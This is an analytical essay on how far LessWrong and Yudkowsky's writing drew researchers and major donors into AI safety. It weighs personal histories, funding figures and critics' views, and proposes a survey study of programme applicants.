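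Max Nadeau and Adam Kaufman both worried about AI before they met anyone who worked on it. Nadeau decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that somebody should make sure it went well, but he didn't know anyone was trying. Kaufman thought superintelligence would be frightening but expected it to come after his death. Both then found the AI safety community at Harvard. Kaufman joined its reading group and thinks that without the club he would have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do". Nadeau went to a workshop in California for what he planned as a three-day stay and remained there for six weeks.

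These two people fit the selection account because they were worried before they had any contact with the field. The student group was a meeting place for them and probably also a gateway, because it turned a vague worry into a job. LessWrong appears in neither story, but the source of the early worry is also missing. A teenager could have picked it up from a film, or from a LessWrong essay he has since forgotten.

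Two other accounts on the same page are the clearest examples of acceleration, though neither is about LessWrong. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thinks friends at Oxford made her take AI safety seriously perhaps six months earlier. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker there, thinks he would probably have entered AI governance anyway, but says a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster.

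The grantmaker who collected the nine histories calls them cherry-picked. Her team funds MATS and many student groups, and she was arguing that such programmes work. She also chose people who had started within the last five years, which leaves out the period when there were the fewest other routes into the field. Most of the histories are summaries by the AI model Claude, which could easily have left out a passing mention of a website, so a summary that doesn't mention LessWrong is weak evidence that the person never read it.

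*How to become an AI safety researcher* draws on interviews with eleven people and warns that they aren't a random sample either. Six of them show how varied the routes into AI safety were.

| Researcher | Early step | What led to safety work | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramana Kumar | The Sequences, around 2008 | A MIRI workshop, then a research grant, then DeepMind | Gateway |
| Alex Turner | HPMOR, 2016 | *Superintelligence*, read during a PhD in AI | Gateway or selection |
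| John Wentworth | His own interest in agency, as a data scientist | A 2018 MIRI series on similar questions | Meeting place |
| Justin Shovelain | The SL4 mailing list, around 2003 | The Singularity Institute's fellows programme | Gateway, but before LessWrong |
| Ondrej Bajgar | An article on Wait But Why | A job in machine learning and growing unease at AI conferences | No sign of LessWrong |
| Dan Hendrycks | A book of moral philosophy, at school | Advice to choose AI over a career in trading | No sign of LessWrong |

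Kumar's case is the strongest evidence that LessWrong is a gateway. The Sequences introduced him to the problem when hardly anyone else was writing about it, and each step he took led to the next. Turner's case is less clear, because *Superintelligence* convinced him, and a doctoral student in AI could easily have found such a well-known book without reading HPMOR first.

Wentworth had known a little about AI safety since college but reached his research questions through his own work. In a comment quoted in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, he says the MIRI series was the first thing he had read on AI alignment that "was actually asking the right questions". He quit his job the year it came out and later got a grant to work on AI safety. He is now one of LessWrong's best-known writers on alignment, so anyone judging by his current devotion to the site would probably guess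 a different route.

### Scientists who came by other roads

Some of the founders of AI safety were worried about AI before LessWrong existed. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig asked what would happen if AI research succeeded in the first edition of their standard textbook, in 1995. Bostrom was writing about superintelligence and existential risk by the early 2000s. LessWrong can't have given Russell or Bostrom the idea, though Bostrom had argued with Yudkowsky online for years and discusses his work in *Superintelligence*.

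The two most famous converts, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, came much later. Both are winners of the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and both gave AI's progress as the main reason they changed their minds. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said that recent language models had impressed him, and that he had come to think digital minds might learn better than brains because many copies can share what each one learns. Bengio changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT came out. When Habryka explains why LessWrong's effect may depend on a few important people, he mentions Hinton as an example of the kind of person who might matter, but he doesn't say that the site persuaded Hinton.

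Hinton and Bengio also don't fit the selection account well. Both worked on AI for decades before turning to safety. An early fascination with thinking machines, the obvious confounder in the comparisons above, is therefore not enough by itself to lead someone to safety work. Something also has to make them worry about AI, and for some people that may have been Yudkowsky's essays.

Those essays reached a few people in industry early on. In a paraphrased transcript of a 2011 phone call (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Jaan Tallinn quotes Moshe Looks, whom he describes as Google's lead developer of general AI. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". The quote is second-hand, and Looks could have agreed with Yudkowsky without changing jobs.

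### Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was the Singularity Institute's most important early backer. In February 2006 he put up $100,000 to match other people's gifts, and in 2007 he provided half of a $400,000 matching fund. He made the first gift before Overcoming Bias or LessWrong existed, so LessWrong cannot have recruited him. Instead, his money helped support the institute while Yudkowsky was writing the Sequences.

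Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, is the clearest example of a donor the writing brought in. In *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat (2018)*, an interview at an EA conference, he says the argument that persuaded him most was recursive self-improvement. An AI that can improve its own design becomes better at improving it, and might soon be impossible to switch off. The mathematician I. J. Good had published the idea in 1965, but Tallinn read it in Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias.

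He read the posts before he gave any money, so the order of events fits the claim. He also had few other ways to hear of the problem. In the 2011 call he said that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring it to his attention, and that the AI developers he had talked to weren't necessarily aware of it. He gave much the same account seven years later, but the 2011 version is better evidence because he gave it soon after the events, when he had had less time to polish the story.

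A selection effect is harder to rule out. Tallinn had finished with Skype and was looking for something to do. He says programming taught him to check an argument for bugs, as he would code, and to give it some probability if he found none. *Superintelligence* might well have persuaded him in 2014 anyway, in which case Yudkowsky brought him into AI safety about five years sooner.

Those five years would have mattered. Tallinn gave small sums to new groups and larger ones to those that did well, and by 2018 he had supported between 10 and 20 organisations and projects. He also lent them his reputation. Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with him, had heard the arguments many times. By Tallinn's account, Price took them seriously only when Tallinn, a practical software man, did.

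Jaan Tallinn committed to a level of giving for 2020 to 2024 in a LessWrong post, *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020). His commitment for 2024 was $42 million, or 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. He exceeded it with $51 million in grants that year, plus $2 million for administration and software, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025). He had made another $4 million in grants by the end of March 2025 and had pledged at least $10 million to that year's round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

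Tallinn is probably a gateway case if exposure means reading Yudkowsky's writing, but not if it means reading the LessWrong website, because he remembers reading the argument on the blog that came before it. His history is therefore more useful for judging what the movement achieved than for deciding whether to keep the forum open.

### Holden Karnofsky and Good Ventures

On the 2011 call, Tallinn mostly answered questions from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was unpersuaded. He compared designing safety tools so early to designing Facebook before anybody used the internet. He also saw few technical credentials at the Singularity Institute, and thought a group with real insight into AI should be able to sell something useful along the way, such as speech recognition.

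Karnofsky's main objection was that an AI need not act at all. It could work like Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Tallinn replied by email that somebody could connect such a system to a trivial program that carried out its suggestions. Karnofsky answered that connecting a car to Google Maps is neither easy nor tempting. He also said he already knew the argument of "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", a LessWrong essay. So he had met some of the best arguments in the Sequences and was still sceptical.

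In May 2012 he posted a long critique of the institute on LessWrong, explaining why GiveWell wouldn't recommend it. In it, he developed the Google Maps idea into a distinction between "tool" and "agent" AI. Four years later he announced that AI risk would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy, and explained how he had changed his mind. He had once assumed that experts somewhere knew why the worry was mistaken. After many conversations with AI researchers and others, he concluded that no established field had that expertise. He had also come to put less weight on his own objection about tools.

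The simple version of the gateway account doesn't fit Karnofsky, who read the arguments and rejected them for years. A weaker version is still defensible, because an analyst of charities in 2011 would have had little reason to spend days arguing about superintelligence without Yudkowsky's institute and its supporters, and people in that community kept arguing with him afterwards. But by the end of 2014, *Superintelligence* was a bestseller and Elon Musk was publicly warning about AI. Karnofsky would probably have encountered the subject by then anyway, so LessWrong may have sped him up only a little or not at all. It may even have slowed him down, if someone with better credentials would have convinced him sooner.

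His change of mind mattered because he advised on the giving of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures supplies most of what Coefficient Giving gives away. The couple were already committed to giving away most of their fortune, so money that didn't go to AI safety might have gone to global health instead, for example to buy malaria nets. Coefficient and Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's global health recommendations from 2026 through 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

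*Coefficient Giving's We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) gives its yearly commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding.

| Year | Committed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion |

Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Coefficient gave over $1 billion across all causes in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*), so AI safety received roughly a third of that year's giving.

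80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives a higher figure for 2025, over $400 million, which Coefficient supplied privately. The two figures may cover different kinds of grant. 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its money from Coefficient, also estimates that donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017 and under $5 billion in total up to mid-2026. Coefficient provided well over half of the funding through 2024. Its grant to Resolution alone is about 18 times the estimate for all donors in 2017.

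LessWrong may have influenced this money less through Karnofsky than through the people who choose the grants. Luke Muehlhauser, now a managing director at Coefficient, wrote prolifically on LessWrong, then ran the Singularity Institute, and joined Open Philanthropy in 2015. He estimates that a new AI grantmaker there would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If the site brought in even one such person who wouldn't otherwise have come, and that person chose better grants than someone else would have, the effect could be large, though a survey would count that person as only one recruit.

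Open Philanthropy has also funded the site. It recommended $2.96 million over two years for Lightcone, including $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory projects, after earlier support in September 2022. The grant is evidence of how much Open Philanthropy valued the site, but not of how the funder came to care about AI.

### Cryptocurrency and FTX

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave MIRI about $764,000 in late 2017 and about $4.4 million in May 2021. That month he also gave the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper. He was familiar with the rationalists' work well before he made these gifts. In 2016 he published an essay urging cryptocurrency researchers and existential risk researchers to listen to one another.

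The claim passes a hoop test, because the essay shows that Buterin's familiarity came before his gifts. The essay doesn't show where his interest came from. Both gifts fell near peaks in the price of cryptocurrency, so their dates probably reflect when he had money to spare rather than when he became worried.

An earlier donor, Jed McCaleb, who helped create the cryptocurrencies Ripple and Stellar, gave MIRI roughly half a million dollars' worth of Ripple's currency around the end of 2013. MIRI's supporters then came largely from LessWrong and the circles around it, so he had probably had some contact with rationalist writing. But contact alone doesn't show that the writing led him to donate, and as a technologist with a new fortune, he could have known the staff socially. He and Buterin should count as undecided.

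Sam Bankman-Fried came to AI safety funding through effective altruism. As a student at MIT he cared mainly about animal welfare, and the philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, suggested that he earn a fortune and give it away. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, paid for the Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and reported about $132 million in grants and investments across several causes by the end of June. After FTX collapsed, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. For LessWrong to have brought him in directly, he must have read the site, or something close to it, before he chose his causes, and the usual account of his life doesn't include that. On that account, the site could have influenced him only indirectly, through whatever it had done to interest effective altruists in AI.

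### Donors at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), about half of the staff take part in a donation-matching programme, and the company matched early employees' donations three to one. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a public benefit fund.

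Nobody has published how much of this will go to AI safety. The company says much of its safety research will continue in-house and that the fund is for other kinds of giving. But even a small share would be large for the field. 80,000 Hours quotes an estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes. One percent of the lower figure is $370 million, more than Coefficient's published total for 2025.

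*KQED's Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* tells how Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his co-founder Jared Kaplan discussed which charities do the most good when they were doctoral students sharing a car. In June 2010 GiveWell's blog published Amodei's explanation of a donation he had made. In May 2011, on the call with Karnofsky and Tallinn, he said that ideas such as "friendly AI" were so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened. His interest in effective charity therefore appears on record before his concern about AI, and he doubted the Singularity Institute's version of that concern when he encountered it. This fits a route through effective giving and AI research better than one through LessWrong.

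The other donors could have come to AI safety by any route. Olson reports close ties to effective altruism among the founders and some employees, but those ties don't show what each person read first. Unlike the earlier funders, these donors are numerous enough to survey. A researcher could ask a few hundred of them now, before they give most of the money, where they first encountered the idea of AI risk and what they would otherwise have supported.

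### One donor against hundreds of recruits

If employing one person in AI safety costs $200,000 a year, Tallinn's 2024 grants would pay for about 255 people for a year. $1 billion from Coefficient would pay for 5,000, several times the number now in the field. A website could therefore matter more by persuading one such donor than by recruiting 200 researchers.

Converting researchers into dollars isn't that simple, because the value of each depends on how scarce it is. When money is plentiful but there are too few trained people to hire, an extra researcher is worth more than her salary and an extra dollar is worth less than it was. Tallinn said in 2011 that the Singularity Institute seemed to have enough funding for what it was doing, and Coefficient says today that staff time is what most limits its impact. Early money can also matter more, since $1 million was about a ninth of the field's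 funding in 2017 and is less than a thousandth of it now.

Habryka expects a large part of LessWrong's impact to come from very few important people. If he is right, any estimate of the total depends on judgements about those few. The table below shows each funder's giving multiplied by the chance that the money would have gone elsewhere without rationalist writing. The chances are invented. The last column assumes that Coefficient gives $1 billion in 2026, that Tallinn gives the same as in 2024, and that all of this money goes to AI safety.

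| Chance for Tallinn | Chance for Coefficient | Expected sum due to the writing, 2024 | Same, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | $41 million | $41 million |
| 80% | 10% | $58 million | $141 million |
| 80% | 50% | $125 million | $541 million |
| 30% | 50% | $99 million | $515 million |

The evidence is better for Tallinn, but by 2026 the judgement about him hardly matters, because the answer depends almost entirely on what Karnofsky, Tuna and Moskovitz would have done without the writing. The expected sums also make that answer look more certain than it is. A 50% chance for Coefficient means that the writing may have produced all of its billion or none of it, not that it produced half. A survey of a thousand researchers can't settle which.

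The chances that LessWrong made the difference should also fall over time. After ChatGPT, a foundation looking for neglected problems would have had many reasons to consider AI safety, regardless of what happened in 2011. If Good Ventures would have started funding AI safety in 2023 without LessWrong, the site deserves credit for the grants made before then and for whatever the early start made possible, but not for most of the $1 billion in 2026.

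Better evidence may already exist. The 2011 call is public because GiveWell regularly published notes of its conversations, and its staff and their successors presumably kept other notes. A note from 2014 or 2015 recording why someone thought AI deserved another look could be close to conclusive evidence, and it would be more reliable than what the same people remember now.

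## People turned away, and people sent into building AI

To estimate LessWrong's net effect on AI safety work, we have to take the number of people it brought into the field and subtract those who would have entered if the site hadn't put them off. We also have to look at what the recruits went on to do, since some readers may have concluded from the essays that AI is the most important technology in history and taken a job making it more powerful.

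Suppose the site brings in 200 people who would otherwise have done something else, and puts off 60 who would otherwise have come. Of the 200, 30 end up making AI more capable, which leaves 170 safety workers. If each of the 30 undoes the good that *h* safety workers do, the net effect is

170 − 60 − 30*h*,

which falls to zero when *h* is about 3.7. These numbers are invented, and both subtractions depend on a counterfactual. An engineer who would have built AI anyway does no extra harm by reading LessWrong first. A student who dislikes the site but joins through a university group is no loss to the field.

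Some recruits only recruit others. *Now what?*, a LessWrong essay on fieldbuilding, discusses the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that you double your impact by bringing in two people like yourself. If everyone did that, nobody would do the research.

Places are limited too. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. An extra applicant from LessWrong therefore mostly changes who gets a place. In a post listed on the EA Forum's *Building effective altruism*, a coach who has worked with more than 70 people trying to enter the field says many of them feel dejected and calls talk of a desperate talent shortage deeply misleading.

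### Negative ratings

In its 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy also asked people how they felt about each of the 34 items on its list, and encouraged them to criticise even on a weak impression. Rose classed ten of the items as rationalist or close to it. On average, respondents more often felt negatively about these ten than about the other 24, and more often said these ten had hindered them. There were exceptions, and the item that scored lowest on feelings was not a rationalist one. Open Philanthropy published the spread of scores but not LessWrong's score.

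Dislike was more common than harm. For all but a few of the 34 items, less than 10% of the impact points came from people who said the item had hindered them. Some of the rationalist items also had a fairly large positive effect overall.

These ratings come from people who stayed. Suppose 1,000 students try a rationalist meetup, and 300 never come back because they disliked it. Another 100 go on to work in the field, 10 of whom disliked the meetup. A survey of the field would include the 10 but not the 300. Most of the 300 would probably never have worked on AI safety anyway, though, so the field did not lose all of them because of the meetup.

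Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* also asked about bad influences, but its analysts warn against simply subtracting these from the good ones. The survey asked which influences had improved people's ability to do good, but for bad influences it asked what had harmed their involvement in EA. Someone could, for example, learn a lot from LessWrong and still feel less at home in EA because of it.

Researchers outside the community can say more about what turns people away. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed people worried about existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared this attitude to distrust of someone who wants to convert you to their religion. Krueger has also written on LessWrong that some claims made there lead established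 researchers to think its users know little and are very sure of themselves.

The Alignment Forum may discourage such people further. Its moderators say working on alignment professionally isn't enough to become a member, and suggest earning members' trust by posting good work on LessWrong.

This is decent evidence that the community's style annoyed academics, but it doesn't show how many of them would otherwise have worked on AI safety. Before ChatGPT, the idea that AI might kill everyone sounded strange no matter who explained it.

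### Men and women

In the 2024 EA Survey, 7.7% of men and 3.6% of women had first heard of EA through LessWrong, and 23.7% of men and 11.3% of women said the site was important in getting them involved. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 89% of respondents gave their sex at birth as male.

LessWrong clearly reaches more men than women, but these figures don't show that it drives women away. If 90 men and 10 women found a site and all of them stayed, a census would show that 90% of its users were men. The census would show the same if 90 men and 90 women found the site and 80 of the women left in disgust.

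The first possibility is at least plausible, because 57% of the 2023 respondents worked in or studied computing, where men are a large majority. The share of men was about the same among the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey, many of whom came to the field through LessWrong. LessWrong may have shaped the field, or women may avoid both LessWrong and alignment research for the same reasons.

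Women in EA were more likely than men to have first heard of it from someone they knew (about 25% versus 15%) or from 80,000 Hours (19.5% versus 14.3%). Some women put off by LessWrong may therefore have found EA another way. LessWrong's staff could measure deterrence by recording new users' gender and checking who was still reading a year later.

### Money and organised recruiting

Some scholars think money and organised outreach did more than persuasive essays to build the field, and also narrowed the range of people who joined it. Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with common values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They argue that four activities sustain it: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

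The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models. She then realises that the community that influenced her biggest decisions is also shaping how companies, universities and governments think about AI.

Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed and several other critics for *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Ahmed said that some professors had used money from FTX's Future Fund to get out of teaching for a semester, and thought of it as just another grant. Jacob Metcalf, of the research institute Data & Society, described a funnel that uses money to draw scientists and policy specialists into one ideology. He said that nonprofits linked to EA spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked what other views of AI this crowds out. Ahmed was still making the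 case about fieldbuilding in a talk at UC Santa Cruz (2025).

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, analysed 4,836 public texts by effective altruists and related groups. Gleiberman argues that effective altruism (EA) has always had a public version about global poverty and a core version about AI and the far future, and that the public version supplies recruits for the core. The Centre for Effective Altruism used the image of a funnel. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that the parts of EA unrelated to existential risk mattered only because they raised visibility and got more people into "the actual plot".

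Gleiberman also shows how much money was available. Open Philanthropy offered university lecturers roughly $30,000 to $50,000 to create and teach courses on EA and the long-term future. It gave more than $5 million to ESPR, the summer camp that Neel Nanda attended before he went into AI safety. One 17-year-old described a year that included an internship, a university scholarship, a $50,000 fellowship and a grant to leave school early and study in Oxford.

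By about 2017, organisers had started to care less about wide publicity and more about finding people already inclined towards the core ideas, which created a deliberate selection effect.

Gleiberman relied on public writing and did not interview members. Public writing is good evidence of what recruiters intended, but weaker evidence of what worked. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) used interviews in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, and argue that EA's funders try to remake whole fields of expertise from within.

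Two of their interviewees complicate the story about money. A graduate student had resisted the arguments for AI safety because they conflicted with what he knew about machine learning, but changed his mind after thinking about the moral value of future people. A computer science professor said he might work on AI safety if he were a better person, but that he would lose his funding and have to support fewer students.

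Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey gives the critics some support. Respondents credited organisations with 60–70% of the impact they attributed to the 34 items, books and other writings with 20–30%, and groups and forums with 10–20%. On the one measure that also included conversations with particular people, conversations got about 30% and writings only 15%. But organisations such as 80,000 Hours also spread ideas, partly through articles, so respondents who credited an organisation weren't always crediting money.

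The best reply to the critics is that Yudkowsky began his essays about ten years before Open Philanthropy made AI a priority. Large grants therefore can't explain the first few dozen researchers, though they could explain much of the growth to more than a thousand.

On the two versions of EA, defenders say "do the most good" is a broad aim, and people with different assumptions will honestly favor different causes. One member Gleiberman quotes took several years to accept the case for the long-term future but "never felt duped". Another, Jan Kulveit, agreed with the core ideas when he found them but thought the arrangement somewhat resembled a conspiracy or a church.

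Sebo (2024), a philosopher, considers the objection that EA is "esoteric", roughly that its real aims differ from the ones it presents to most people. He suggests that EA is partly esoteric, because people who want to do the most good often have to pursue it indirectly, through more immediate aims.

The complaint about who gets in is harder to answer. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone you already know than to vet a stranger. If everyone hires that way, the field will stay narrow whether or not anyone wants it to.

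### From the essays to the AI companies

Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in these movements before turning against them, makes the boldest accusation. In the interview with Hendrix, Torres said DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all came out of a group of ideologies that includes rationalism and effective altruism. Torres thinks that without those ideologies, almost certainly nobody would now be talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.

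DeepMind's early history partly supports this. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. They met Peter Thiel through the event, and he became one of the company's first investors. Tallinn also invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round. Thiel and Tallinn were also two of the most important early donors to AI safety.

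In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding and was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was needling a man who wants such companies stopped, so he may have exaggerated. But he was there when OpenAI began and had no obvious need to share the credit.

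These stories need the same tests as the stories of safety researchers. Legg finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008, before LessWrong existed, so the site can't have given him the idea. He and Hassabis lacked money. The summit may have helped them get it sooner, but other investors would probably have become interested after neural networks made rapid progress in 2012. In that case, the summit would have accelerated their work by a few years, which matters a great deal to people who think safety research needs more time.

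In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka writes that at least four of the leaderships of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI "have clearly been heavily influenced by ideas from LessWrong". He offers this as evidence that the site reaches important people, but a critic could use it as evidence against the site. The ideas may have made these leaders more careful, or convinced them that they had to build AGI before somebody worse did.

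In a second paper, *Effective Altruism: doing transhumanism better* (2023), Gleiberman argues that warning about AI and wanting to build it go together. Transhumanists, who want technology to take people beyond their biological limits, emphasised the dangers of AI while also calling for its creation. This would explain why the same circle produced both safety researchers and AI companies.

Habryka is unsure whether the circle around Lightcone has done more good than harm, and expects the harm to be about as large as the good. He said this while raising money, so he had a reason to leave it out.

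He is talking about the wider community, and he believes Lightcone has reduced the harm. A donor could accept all of that and still fund the site. But anyone who credits LessWrong with the good done by people it influenced also has to count the harm such people did. If the good and the harm are each between 80 and 120 units, the net effect could be anything from −40 to +40, and a more accurate count of recruits would hardly narrow that range.

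### Safety jobs at AI companies

Many AI safety researchers work for the companies that build the most powerful models, and people in the field disagree about whether to count them as successes. Open Philanthropy in effect counted them as successes in its 2020 survey. OpenAI scored much better with the survey's career weights than without them, because its employees tended to get high weights and to say that OpenAI had increased their impact. Soon after the survey, some of OpenAI's staff left and founded Anthropic, which could count as either a safety project or another competitor in the race to build powerful AI.

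The case for these jobs is that the companies have the models and the computing power, and somebody there has to make the systems safe. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models, though some employees report having little more access than academics. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, was able to do research there that had no commercial use, but he suspects this has become harder.

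Part of the case against is that companies can control what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. A company can also point to its safety team to reassure the public while it builds AI faster.

Some safety research also improves AI products. Researchers worried about AI risk helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract millions of users.

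People and organisations credited with bringing recruits into AI safety disagree about where to send them. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, urged 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. His post, listed under LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding*, received 272 points and 71 comments.

In the invented example, the site produced 170 safety workers and put off 60 people, for a net gain of 110 before subtracting any harm from the 30 who build AI. If 70 of the 170 worked at AI companies, a critic who counted them as zero would put the gain at 40, and one who counted them as harmful might find no gain. Anyone following recruits' careers should record each person's employer and what they work on, so that people who disagree about OpenAI can work out their own totals.

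## A study plan that combines the methods

The best way to fill the gaps in this evidence is to ask people about AI before they enter the field, then see who enters. Training programmes could easily help because they hear from thousands of applicants a year, but few have tried. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 training programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* and found that none had published a comparison with people who didn't take part.

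A study starting in January 2027 could test an updated version of the earlier claim: of the people who read at least 20 hours of LessWrong and begin full-time AI safety work within the next five years, at least a fifth would not have begun in that time if they had never come across the site.

### A list of entrants

The research team first lists everyone who began full-time AI safety work in 2026, to learn where entrants come from. It then makes a new list each year and checks it for the study's participants.

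The team should use records that organisations keep for their own purposes. Posting a link and asking for volunteers would repeat the EA Survey's problem. In 2020, 465 of its respondents came through 80,000 Hours and 90 through LessWrong or a Slate Star Codex page on Reddit, according to Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*.

| Record | Whom it catches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pages | Most researchers and policy staff at nonprofits and institutes | Company teams that don't publish names |
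| Programme intakes | Newcomers, with dates | People who go straight into a job |
| Authors of safety papers | Academics and company researchers | Policy, operations and fieldbuilding staff |
| Grant records | Independent researchers and new groups | Most people on a salary |

The study could start from existing lists of candidates. 80,000 Hours has long invited people who want to reduce AI risk to share their details with employers, and its headhunters now search a database of more than 16,000 candidates. But according to its August 2026 job advertisement, *Talent Database Lead*, roughly half of the people hired for the roles the headhunters work on were never in the database. For the most important searches, the figure is nearer two-thirds. The missing people probably have weaker ties to effective altruism and LessWrong than those in the database, so a study that relied on it would overstate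 LessWrong's importance.

Chris Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go* covers more than 600 people from nine fellowships. Over a tenth of them went on to a second fellowship, so anyone combining the programmes' participant lists has to remove duplicates. These lists also miss people who change jobs inside an AI company. In 23 interviews with hiring managers, researchers and funders, MATS found that AI companies rely heavily on their own engineers to fill jobs turning safety research into products.

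The overlap between two lists helps estimate how many people are missing from both. Suppose a list built from staff pages and grant records has 500 new entrants, a list built from intakes and papers has 300, and 150 people are on both. The second list then includes 30% of the people on the first. If it includes the same share of all entrants, there were 300 ÷ 0.3 = 1,000 entrants, and the merged list of 650 has about two-thirds of them. Engineers who switch teams are likely to be missing from both lists, so the true number could be higher.

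Two people should decide independently which jobs count as AI safety work, without knowing what anyone has read.

### Rejected applicants and classmates

The study compares LessWrong readers with non-readers, and it needs many of each, both among people who end up working in AI safety and among people who don't. Applicants to training programmes are the easiest to find. Kairos (2026) reports that SPAR, its research training programme, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 intake, counts 2,203 applicants, 126 offers and 63 people on the waiting list.

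The team should enrol applicants before the programme announces its decisions, and keep those who later withdraw. If it enrolled only successful applicants, it would be studying people mentors had picked, perhaps partly because they sounded like LessWrong readers.

Rejected applicants may be nearly as able as those accepted, because application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three earlier intakes (MATS, 2026). Many rejected applicants try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, so the team has to find out what rejected applicants do next instead of assuming that they stayed out. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* mentions another useful group, people who miss out because of a visa, money, location or timing, which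 have little to do with talent.

A study of applicants alone can't show whether LessWrong led anyone to apply, so the team also needs students with similar training who haven't applied. University departments could email everyone on the courses that applicants come from and invite them to a study of how people choose careers in technology. That description is honest because the questionnaire covers many influences. If the invitation singled out LessWrong, the site's fans would be more likely than other students to sign up.

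As calculated earlier, detecting an effect of a fifth takes about 3,200 keen readers and 3,200 equally keen non-readers, so the team should aim for about 10,000 participants. *List of databases/job boards to source promising job candidates from* names more than a dozen organisations with applicant pools or contact lists. It also suggests posting on LessWrong and Scott Alexander's blog, but this study should avoid recruiting from either.

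### The questionnaire

Applicants would answer these questions before they hear whether they have a place:

> 1. Which of these have you read, watched or taken part in? For each, give the month and year you started and roughly how many hours you have spent on it.
> 2. Before you started the first of them, what had you read, built or studied related to AI?
> 3. At that time, how likely did you think it was that AI would cause a catastrophe? (Give a percentage, or answer "I had never thought about it".)
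> 4. When did you first consider working on AI safety, and what had you been planning to do before then?
> 5. Which other ways into the field did you know of by then, such as a course, a student group, an adviser or a friend who worked in it?
> 6. If you had never come across [source], what is the percentage chance that you would be applying today? If you would still have applied at some point, in what year?
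> 7. If you don't get a place, what is the percentage chance that you will be working on AI safety in eighteen months?

Classmates would answer the first five, then estimate their chance of working on AI safety in five years.

The first question should list LessWrong, HPMOR, Alexander's blog and competing sources in random order. The list should also include news events, because Kairos says many recent applicants trace their interest to events such as the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. The second question is about what people did, because a programming project is easier to date than an old feeling. The sixth question should appear three times, once for LessWrong and twice for other sources picked at random, so that respondents can't easily tell which source the team cares about.

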